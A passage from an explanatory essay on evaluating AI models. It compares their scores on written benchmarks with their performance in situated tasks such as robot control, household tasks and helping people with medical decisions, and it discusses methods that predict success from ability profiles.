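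The controls also put the models at a disadvantage. Children could act at every moment, while the models were limited to one picture per script and 30 scripts per episode. The agent turns in steps of 6 degrees, so the best available heading may be as much as 3 degrees off. Over a distance of 20 units, that error puts the agent about one unit to the side (20 × tan 3° ≈ 1.05), which is its own width and enough to miss a small sphere. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw a model line up almost correctly, roll past the goal and have to come back. The children could also apply what they had learned from one task to the next, whereas the models started every task afresh.

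The children had watched a two-minute introduction to the game, so Mecattaf and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the prompt included a solved example with pictures. Because of the cost, they tried this only on the first three levels. The example made little difference overall. Gemini did worse on Levels 2 and 3, and GPT-4o did better on both. On Level 3, GPT-4o's new score reached the lower end of the range covering the middle half of the children's scores. With only 12 attempts per level, some of these changes are probably due to chance.

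### Deciding what to do and doing it

A low score in Animal-AI may come from a bad decision or from a good decision carried out clumsily. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made these easier to tell apart. It tested 24 models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. Some are household tasks in which the model chooses broad actions, and others require it to specify small movements. Six subsets target abilities such as common sense, complex instructions, spatial awareness, visual perception and long-term planning.

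The models did well on the high-level tasks, but on low-level manipulation the best of them, GPT-4o, averaged 28.9%. The two kinds of task differ in more than the size of the actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of action size. Still, it suggests that models of that period could often work out what needed doing in a kitchen when they could not have done it with a robot arm.

*Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents KidGym, a test with 12 tasks based on the Wechsler scales, a set of intelligence tests for children. The tasks are set in flat, cartoon-like scenes such as a farm or a supermarket. The model chooses whole actions, such as picking up a basketball, instead of controlling small movements. Every object has a label, and a drawing of a backpack shows what the agent is carrying. KidGym is therefore a closed-loop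 situated task in which the model does not have to steer a body.

The strongest models in the study, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came close to full marks on some tasks. They were especially good at learning new rules, as in a task where the model sorts animals by a rule that may be false, such as that faster animals are heavier. They did less well at reasoning about abstract shapes, noticing how many objects were in a pile, and combining several rules. They were also weaker at planning, as in a maze where the agent has to collect coloured keys in a sensible order to get through locked doors. Poor steering can't explain these failures, so at least some of them, in models up to GPT-5, came from problems with perception and with planning several moves ahead.

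Butter-Bench (2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, supports the same conclusion with a real robot. The robot resembled a robotic vacuum cleaner and could drive, rotate, dock with its charger, take photographs and exchange messages with people. A language model had to use it to fetch a block of butter from another room. The newsletter In the Loop reported that no model scored above 40%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, while a human control group scored close to 100%. The robot has no fingers to coordinate, so the task mostly tests integration of context and adaptive action. The model has to combine a person's request with a series of photographs and find a way through a building.

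### Ten tasks for a humanoid

By late 2026, evaluators were testing newer models on much more complicated robots. In October, Artificial Analysis, the firm that lists MMLU-Pro as a legacy test, released AA-Robotics v0.1, in which models control physical robot arms in its laboratory. A month later it described a simulated successor, AA-Robotics-Sim, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The simulated robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Models control it through a coding-agent harness, so they can write and run their own programs.

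For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it has written, which may contain notes or working code. It then gets ten scored episodes in ten more scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts, and starts each one with a fresh copy of those files. The details of the task also change, such as which tune to play or which shelf to reach. Practice therefore helps only if the model has written down something that applies to new scenes and details.

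OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, in 41. Astra's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which scenes came up, but the gap between the other two is too small to show which is better.

Success varied widely by task. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. The other 21 came from six tasks: making a chess move, putting a box on a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, loading a dishwasher and loading a washing machine.

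None of the 21 came from the washing machine, because no model got any laundry into it. With the dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, ten for each model.

The scoring system gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra scored 71.0 rather than the 61 it would have received for completed tasks alone. It averaged about 26 points out of 100 on the 39 episodes it failed, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about the same on its own failures. A typical failed attempt made some progress but left most of the task unfinished.

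The abacus task adds perception and movement to a sum that could also appear on a written test. The sum is trivial for these models, but to get the mark, the model has to read the starting number from the position of the beads and then move the right beads without knocking others. Astra did this ten times out of ten. The piano and the conveyor also have solid parts that behave predictably. Laundry changes shape whenever a hand closes on it, so a movement that worked once may fail the next time. Softness can't be the whole explanation for the difficulty, because a dish is as rigid as an abacus bead, but a hand has to pick the dish up from a table, turn it and release it in a crowded rack.

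### Language models against specialised policies

Most robots that handle objects run a *policy*, a program trained to turn camera images and joint positions into movements. If language models understand tasks well but handle objects badly, they should beat these policies on some tests and lose on others. RoboColiseum, which opened in August 2026, is a platform with 78 simulated tasks on which the two can be compared. Its report of 20 October, which 新浪科技 (Sina Tech) covers in *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), compares four language models with several specialised policies.

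Overall, two policies, Paimon (77.54 out of 100) and HiDream-O1-Embodied (76.92), finished just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (76.28) and GPT-6 Astra (75.99), the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.91 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 66.86.

The platform also scores abilities separately. Astra, Sol and Opus all beat the best policy at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but on general manipulation the language models scored between 38.79 and 46.70, and the policies between 63.20 and 66.13. EmbodiedBench found the same pattern a year and a half earlier with much weaker models. The comparison between policies and language models is not quite even, because the policies kept their own training and control systems while the language models shared a harness called Agent2Act. Argon also ran with less reasoning effort than the other three because it responded too slowly otherwise.

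In one demonstration, which did not count towards the scores, Astra had to lift a cooking pot with two arms. It recognised the pot but brought the grippers in at awkward angles. When the researchers told it explicitly how to take hold, it went for the handles and held the pot steadily. The arms were capable of the movement, so the initial failure was less in motor control than in combining what Astra could see with what it had presumably learned about pots to work out where to grip.

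Astra failed at other tasks even with help. It fitted a round block into its hole but could not line up a phone charger with the socket. When controlling a pair of hands with 20 finger joints each, it touched a bowl with the fingers but never got a stable grip, even after the researchers supplied the positions and shapes of the fingers and palms.

The platform also degraded the camera images by dropping frames, covering part of the lens and adding noise. All four language models became worse at following instructions. Opus lost about 20 points, Argon 26, Astra 32 and Sol 77. Sol fell from 95.5 to about 18. An evaluator who tested it only with clean images would have concluded that it was almost perfect. This is the most direct evidence about perception in the RoboColiseum results, because only the image quality changed. Real cameras also get dirty and drop frames, though perhaps not as badly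 as in this test.

It is less certain whether the simulated scores carry over to real robots. A promotional article from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, reports a correlation of 89.5% between simulation and reality, and a difference of less than 10% between a model's results in the two. Without knowing which systems and tasks those figures are based on, nobody can tell whether they apply to language models, which have different strengths from the policies that most robots use.

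### Taking away feedback, depth and memory

RoboColiseum also includes ablations on GPT-6 Astra that remove one kind of information at a time from the harness. After each movement, the full harness gives the model the distance between where the robot ended up and where it was supposed to be. It also provides depth measurements, which give the distance to objects in the camera's view, and a record of the model's earlier attempts.

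| Information removed | Success with it | Success without it | Other changes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on how far a movement missed | 90% on 10 tasks | 80% | Decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes |
| Depth measurements | 90% on 10 tasks | 80% | Movement steps per task rose from 118.8 to 158.2 |
| Record of earlier attempts | 4 of 4 block layouts | 2 of 4 | Decisions rose from 27.5 to 66.5, and time from 64.7 to 131.8 minutes |

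The samples are too small for the success rates alone to be convincing. On ten tasks, a fall from 90% to 80% is one more failure. In the memory test, even if the record made no difference, both failures would have occurred in the group without it about 21% of the time (6 of the 28 ways to place two failures among eight attempts).

The extra work is better evidence because it has a plausible cause in each case. Without feedback, the model still received the current image and the robot's state, but it needed about twice as many decisions to finish a task. This bears on adaptive action because, without a measure of how far its hand missed, the model has less information for correcting its next attempt. Removing depth information affected perception. The model had to estimate distances from ordinary images, and it issued about a third more movement steps. It still finished sooner on average,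 according to 华尔街见闻, possibly because it no longer spent time using the depth tools.

The two failures without a record resemble the forgetful search behind two walls. Both times, Astra had picked up the block but got stuck trying to put it down, repeating much the same movement. The current image showed a block in the gripper and a hole below, as it had after every earlier attempt, so Astra couldn't tell from the image that this approach had already failed. It needed its history for that, so the task tests integration as well as action.

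### More demonstrations and more time

A score also depends on how much help the model gets and how long it may keep trying. The most extensive study of both is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Joint Research Team, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks, from single robot arms on a table to humanoids and navigation through buildings.

Specialised policies usually train on demonstrations that come with a benchmark. To give Astra similar preparation, the researchers let it study the same demonstrations before the test and write itself a package of notes, reference movements, pictures and code. During the test, Astra could consult the package but not add to it. This raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks from SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark. In one task, Astra adjusted a two-handed movement for a work surface 4 to 5 centimetres higher or lower than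 in the demonstration, rather than simply replaying what it had seen. However, the benefit shrank as the test tasks became less similar to the demonstrations.

The researchers also allowed Astra up to ten times the official number of steps. On RoboDojo, which requires precise work with robot arms, this roughly tripled the success rate to 81.9%, which implies a rate of about 27% at the official limit. About three-quarters of the episodes that were unfinished at that limit ended in success. On Bench2Dex, the extra time more than doubled the success rate.

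The extra steps helped because Astra often noticed a failed grasp and changed its approach, as in the retry calculation above. Under the official step limit, Astra would have appeared only a third as capable on RoboDojo as it was with time to recover. But a robot that needs ten times as long may be useless in practice, in which case the lower figure may be the relevant one.

The Galbot Team, a robotics group, obtained lower scores with the same model on some of the same benchmarks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra combined with a policy called π0.5 reached 48% on a subset of RoboDojo. On DexJoCo, a test of skilled hand movements, a similar combination succeeded in five of ten trials, whereas the Joint Research Team reports 87.3%. The tasks and the help Astra received differed, so both teams' results may be correct. Astra's RoboDojo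 scores of 48% and 82% are incomplete without the harness and the step limit.

BEHAVIOR, one of the 12 benchmarks, has the best claim to reflect what people want from a household robot. For BEHAVIOR-1K, a version of the benchmark, researchers chose the activities by asking people what they would like robots to do for them, which is close to the starting point that de Vries and colleagues recommended. Astra had its lowest success rates on BEHAVIOR and a test of long journeys through buildings. Both involve many subgoals, and the robot has to keep track of which ones it has completed. BEHAVIOR already has a generous step limit, so the researchers did not extend it tenfold, and too few steps is a less likely explanation for the low result.

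The researchers attribute many of the remaining failures to this kind of difficulty in tracking the state of a task. Astra often could not confirm that an action had worked or identify which condition of the task was still unmet. In a prototype test with no demonstrations, where the simulated world kept moving while the model processed its next step, it sometimes lost track of other changes it had made, such as a refrigerator door it had left open. Its information could also be out of date by the time the robot moved. Astra showed these gaps in integration and adaptive action even though it nearly mastered several shorter manipulation benchmarks.

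### Which gaps have narrowed

Navigation has probably improved the most. The 2025 models tested on Butter-Bench mostly failed to fetch butter from another room. A year later, the Galbot Team found that GPT-6 Astra reached the right place in 92% of trials on RxR, a later relative of the Room2Room route-following task. In a set of scanned homes, it found the object it was looking for in 82% of trials. It took substantial detours on these searches, so it was better at eventually finding objects than at deciding where to look first. Butter-Bench used a physical robot and included dealing with people, so these figures don't show that Astra would succeed on it.

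Comparing models on the same test gives a fairer measure of progress. Anthropic's own suite, Embody, covers several kinds of robot and several ways of controlling them. Claude Opus 4, from 2025, had a composite score of 0.115, and the later Claude Mythos Preview had 0.389, which is still far from the maximum. Both scores come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic says a general-purpose model with no robotics training could, on a good run, walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze or move a plate from a counter to a stove. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the leading system gained more between August and November 2026 than in the whole year before, which would mean that progress has since become faster.

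Recovery from mistakes has improved too. The 2024 models in Animal-AI often overshot a sphere and used up their limited scripts turning back. GPT-6 Astra can use many more attempts productively, as RoboDojo shows, but it remains unreliable after mistakes it can't undo. On eight real robot set-ups, the Joint Research Team also found that extra attempts were much harder to get than in simulation, because safety rules, machine wear and the need to act in time limit how long a robot can keep trying.

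In the same real-robot experiments, Astra acted adaptively when it moved a camera to get a view it needed for its next step. It also did well at grasping objects on a table.

Control of contact between a hand and an object has improved less evenly. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (虎嗅 [Huxiu], 2026) reports two tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. Even with so few attempts, a difference that large can hardly be chance. The block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl, but the puzzle piece needs more precise placement. GPT-6.2 Astra's ten successes at the conveyor show that a language model can sometimes fit parts together precisely, at least in simulation and after practice. These models still mostly fail at tasks involving cloth, flexible fingers or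 unfamiliar mechanisms, both in simulation and on real robots.

Speed is a more basic obstacle to some movements. In the RoboColiseum ablations, GPT-6 Astra and the robot together took about two minutes per decision, but a walking robot may need a new command every 20 milliseconds to stay upright. 虎嗅 reports that when someone connected Astra directly to a four-legged robot at that rate, it ran for only five seconds. Teams that work with legged robots therefore usually let the language model decide where to go and use a fast, separately trained controller for balance. A successful walk across a room in such a test is evidence of how well the model navigates, but not of whether it can keep a robot upright.

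## Whether static scores predict performance in situated tasks

Robot tests take far more time and money than written ones, so developers could run far fewer of them if written tests predicted how models do in situated tasks. Written scores may rank models correctly without showing how often any of them will succeed, so their predictive value depends on what the developer wants to know.

### The right order at the wrong level

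Suppose a company gives four models a quiz about its refund policies and then tries each of them at its support desk.

| Model | Quiz questions answered correctly | Customer requests resolved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% |
| B | 90% | 40% |
| C | 85% | 35% |
| D | 80% | 30% |

The two columns rank the models identically, so their rank correlation (a correlation between positions rather than scores) is 1. If the company only wants to pick the best of the four, the quiz is enough. But every model scores 50 points lower at the desk than on the quiz. A manager who put model A in charge of the desk, expecting it to succeed 95% of the time, would find that it failed more than half the customers.

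The company could still make good forecasts by subtracting 50 from each quiz score, but it would know this only after running both tests on several models, and it would have to assume that the next model will show the same gap. A fifth model, trained on questions similar to the quiz, might score 95% on it but resolve only 30% of requests. Another, trained on thousands of real customer conversations, might resolve 70%.

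### What written tests have in common

Models that score well on one static benchmark tend to score well on others. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests, using scores from March 2024, and found that every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Both figures are higher than those for people, whose scores on different mental tests typically correlate 0.45 to 0.50, with a general factor accounting for 40 to 50% of the variation.

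Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable than a person's, and reliable scores correlate more closely. The 12 tests were also rather similar. All were written, most drew their questions from MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the general factor. Their result is good evidence that a model that does well on one written test will do well on another, but not that it will do well at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

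Even among written tests, the agreement is weaker than the average correlation suggests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, including seven of GLUE's nine tasks but not MMLU. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

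τ is 1 if two benchmarks rank every pair of models in the same order, and 0 if they do so for only half the pairs. The average τ was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had been better prepared for some tests, so they trained every model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it, which required 1,464 trained versions. Average τ rose to 0.76, meaning agreement on 88% of pairs of models, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variation in scores explained by the largest component, which is comparable to a general factor, rose from 70% to 86%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar results without training questions. Two mathematics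 tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models quite differently at first but much more similarly after the models had been prepared.

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation, which masks something like a general level of ability. For someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job, the higher figure is relevant because it reflects the model's potential. A company that uses a model without further training also gets its uneven preparation, so the relevant figure is 0.52.

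The 61 models also vary widely in size, from the smallest version of Pythia, with 70 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), to models with 14 billion. Almost any test will rank the smallest models near the bottom, which makes benchmarks agree more. Buyers usually choose between models of similar strength, whose scores are closer together, so benchmarks are more likely to rank them differently.

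### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the 24-benchmark study, accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, including that models exploit quirks in the data and that results often fail to transfer to the real world. Benchmarks have still driven real progress, and Hardt thinks this is because they rank models well. Hardt considers model rankings, rather than accuracy figures, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

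The evidence comes mainly from image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers often tested ideas on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, before moving to the much larger ImageNet. Popular models rank in much the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. The main ImageNet-era models, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar data sets.

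Hardt is more cautious about language models. In the ImageNot experiment, every model was trained on the same images. Language models are trained on different and often undisclosed collections of text, so a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". Hardt proposes preparing all models equally.

A further problem arises when people combine many tests into one ranking by averaging each model's positions. Suppose model A beats model B on one test and B beats A on another, so they tie. Now add a weak model C, which comes between A and B on the first test and last on the second. B drops to third on the first test, and A takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. GLUE avoids this because it averages scores, not positions. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken,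 though fixable.

Even the image results involve a fairly small step. ImageNet has different pictures from CIFAR-10, but the system still assigns one label to each. Moving from a quiz to a closed-loop task changes the kind of task as well as the inputs, and Hardt's examples can't show whether rankings would stay the same.

### Coding scores and robot control

Playground's Robot Intelligence Index comes closer to showing whether static scores predict performance in situated tasks. The index combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating per system. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. Playground evaluates models for outside developers, so it has an interest in concluding that robot skill needs separate testing.

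Across 21 language models in the index, robot ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on 13 independent coding benchmarks, so the coding scores alone could roughly predict the order of the robot ratings. The correlation is high because these models control robots by writing code.

Predictions from coding scores would have been too low for the newest leaders. Playground fitted a trend line to the 13 models released before October 2026, most of which lie within about 90 to 160 points of it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, rates 382 points above the line. Against a rival it should only match based on its coding scores, its odds are about nine to one (10^(382/400) ≈ 9), so it has a 90% chance of coming out ahead instead of the predicted 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 points above the line, which roughly triples its odds.

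Better coding can't account for GPT-6.2 Astra's jump in robot rating. Its rating was 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, while the average coding percentile rose from 79 to 86. Coding improved much more between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, from the 64th to the 84th percentile, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Playground also adjusted for each model's score on Artificial Analysis's main index, a broader measure of ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was still 362 points above the trend.

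Playground suggests that some laboratories have begun training their models specifically for robots, although it notes that public results can't show where the gains come from. If that is right, the problem is the same as in the support desk example, where one model had learned from real conversations. Scores on one test can predict scores on another when developers have trained their models in similar ways, but this can stop being true as soon as one developer starts training for the second test's subject.

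The index measures how systems compare with one another, so a large lead does not mean that a system performs well in absolute terms. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0, the best robot policy of October 2024, were about 100 to 1. Yet the leading language model completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model use.

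The 13 tests measure coding, and Artificial Analysis gives most of the weight in its index to tests that let a model use tools, so none of this evidence directly concerns MMLU or GLUE. There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for MMLU and robot control. It would be hard to obtain one for current models because their MMLU scores are close together near the top, where prompt style can change their ranking.

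### People using a chatbot for medical decisions

Medicine offers something closer to a direct check. Models that do well on medical licensing questions, like those in MMLU, are an obvious choice for giving the public medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* after a 2025 preprint, tested how well they do this.

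Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on what the person should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was a search engine or a trusted website for most people. Each group gave 600 responses.

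When the models received the full text of a scenario and answered alone, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group.

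The transcripts show where the models' knowledge got lost.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop is partly due to people leaving out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the person never supplied any more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

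The second drop happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Neither difficulty arises in a licensing exam, because the question contains every symptom that matters and nobody has to be persuaded of the answer.

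Bean and colleagues also checked whether scores on exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. But a model's score on the questions for a given scenario had almost no relationship to how well people did on that scenario with the same model. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the scenario.

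The researchers also tested whether simulated patients could predict the results with real people. They told a second language model to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it the scenario, and let it consult the first model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which is closer to the human result than the models' solo score but still far too high. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

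The simulations were also not a reliable guide to which scenarios real users would find difficult. When GPT-4o's simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing an action, its real users scored about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' scores and the real users' scores.

This is strong evidence that models don't perform at the same level with users as they do on exam questions. It is much weaker evidence about whether the two settings rank models differently, because only three models were tested. Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation. That reversal may be chance, because each conversation figure has a margin of about 6 points either way. Some scenarios also had very few exam questions. Tinnitus had six, so one answer moved the score by 17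 points, and scores that noisy would correlate poorly with any other measure.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking people for missing symptoms. The participants were also only imagining that they were ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit or the gap would grow.

### One model, 74.2% and 41.3%

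A current model's results appear at first to show the same gap. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as the human professional's.

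The two percentages count different things, so the 33-point difference between them doesn't measure how much worse the model does at real work. The exam score is a share of questions, while the other is a share of projects, each of which may involve dozens of decisions. An exam answer is correct if it matches a stored one, but a successful project has to stand comparison with a professional's. Each percentage also depends on how hard the test's creators made the items. Adding a thousand easy questions to the exam would have raised the score and widened the gap without any change in the model.

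The difference between Fable's scores need not mean much, because the same reliability at each step can produce both. A system that gets each step right 74.2% of the time, and has to get three steps right in a row, finishes the job 0.742³, or about 41%, of the time. The match with Fable's scores is a coincidence.

The exam score also depends on the harness. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* from reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to a summary of its results. With tools, the exam is no longer a purely static test, since what the model finds in one search affects what it does next. However, its answers are still compared with the same stored answers, and its work doesn't have to satisfy a user.

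Comparisons within one test are more informative. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable about a year after the index appeared. That is a large improvement on the same kind of work, although the newest figures come from a company testing its own model. Using Fable's score to forecast the share of freelance jobs it could take over would require the index's projects to be a representative sample of such jobs, and clients to judge the work as the index's judges do.

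### Predicting from a profile of abilities

If total scores don't predict performance on new tasks well enough, researchers could try more detailed measures. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare a benchmark score to the share of attempts that a high jumper clears. An athlete who clears 85% may be excellent or may have faced low bars. Someone who knows the athlete can clear two metres can predict the result at any height. Similarly, they argue, researchers can learn little from an MMLU score of 85% about why a model failed the other 15% or how it will do on other tasks.

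Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, worked out how to measure the bars. The method has four steps:

1. Write a scoring guide for each of 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, or understanding other minds. The levels run from 0 (not needed) to 5 and above.
2. Have a language model apply the guides to every test item. The Sally-Anne test, for example, might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.
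3. Run each system on the items, and find the level on each scale at which it succeeds half the time. That level is its ability, and the 18 levels together are its profile.
4. Train a small statistical program to predict, from an item's demands, whether a given system will succeed.

In one illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile predicts failure because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the system has a 2. A single total would suggest an easy success, since the system's average ability is well above the average demand.

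Zhou and colleagues tested predictions of whether 15 language models would succeed on individual items, using 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. They measured how often the predictor gave a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A benchmark average can't beat 50% on this measure because it gives every item the same chance. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

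| Items to predict | Success rated above failure | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 84% | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

Forecasting a model's success rate requires a low calibration error. If the program predicts that a model will succeed on 60% of a new set of items, the true figure should usually be close to that, although errors on particular benchmarks may be larger than the 4-point average. A language model trained to predict success directly from the wording of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but much worse on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned features of the old questions that did not carry over.

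The method can also clear up arguments caused by comparing unlike tests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), which marked the study's publication in *Nature*, cites the dispute over whether AI can reason. One side's tests demanded much higher levels of reasoning than the other's, so both sides could be right about their own results.

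However, the "new" benchmarks were also sets of written items. Zhou and colleagues say that few of their tests involved dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions, and the items covered only a narrow range of spatial and physical reasoning. Predictions for new benchmarks also worsened most for reasoning models, which are closer to the models people use today. These data cannot show whether the 18 scales predict how a model controls a robot.

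Prunty and colleagues extended the idea to jobs. They built profiles for six AI systems, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from about 19,500 benchmark items. Then they asked 410 employees in fields from warehousing to customer service what their jobs require. Each employee chose five important activities and designed an imaginary "robot helper" for each one by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities (on a logarithmic scale), weighted by those points.

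Suppose a system scores 6 for knowledge and 2 for planning. If employees give an activity 80 points for knowledge and 20 for planning, the system's suitability for it is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. With the points reversed, it is 2.8. These scores can help a company decide where to try the system first, but they are not probabilities of success. If the first activity requires a planning level of at least 3, the system will fail every time despite its suitability score of 5.2. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this limit, because employees said how important each ability was but did not say how much of it the work needs. The researchers compare the scores to a shortlist of job candidates who still have to pass a probationary period.

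Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little between activities. This looks like the general factor again, but it is partly a result of the employees' answers. They gave a lot of points to planning, memory and language for nearly every activity, and when the weights are similar, the same system tends to come first each time.

To check the method, Prunty and colleagues created 20 imaginary systems with known abilities, simulated their test results, and estimated their suitability scores from those results. The estimates correlated 0.91 with the true scores. But the simulation and the analysis shared the same assumptions about how abilities combine, so this shows that the method is internally consistent. The researchers have not yet compared the method's scores with how well the systems do the work.

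The profiles do agree with robot tests on one point. All six systems were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects out of sight. This agreement is encouraging because the items were mostly text and the systems never touched anything. However, the models were tested on their own, and a company would rarely use them that way. A harness that records which doors are open and where each object was last seen can make up for some of what a model fails to track, so a profile of the model alone would underestimate the system the company runs.

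## What realism costs, and whether a failure can be interpreted

If scores on written tests are a poor guide to how often a system will succeed at staffing a support desk or loading a dishwasher, it can be tested on those tasks directly. Such tests are slow and expensive, so they yield few results, and it is often hard to tell why a system failed. Psychologists argued over the same problem when some of them wanted to study memory outside the laboratory.

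### Everyday memory and everyday chemistry

In a 1978 talk, Neisser criticized a century of laboratory research on memory on three grounds. He said the research had found little that a small child couldn't have guessed, such as that people remember more after studying for longer. It had neglected questions people care about, such as why they forget appointments. And it used materials, such as lists of unrelated words, so unlike anything in daily life that nobody should expect the results to apply there.

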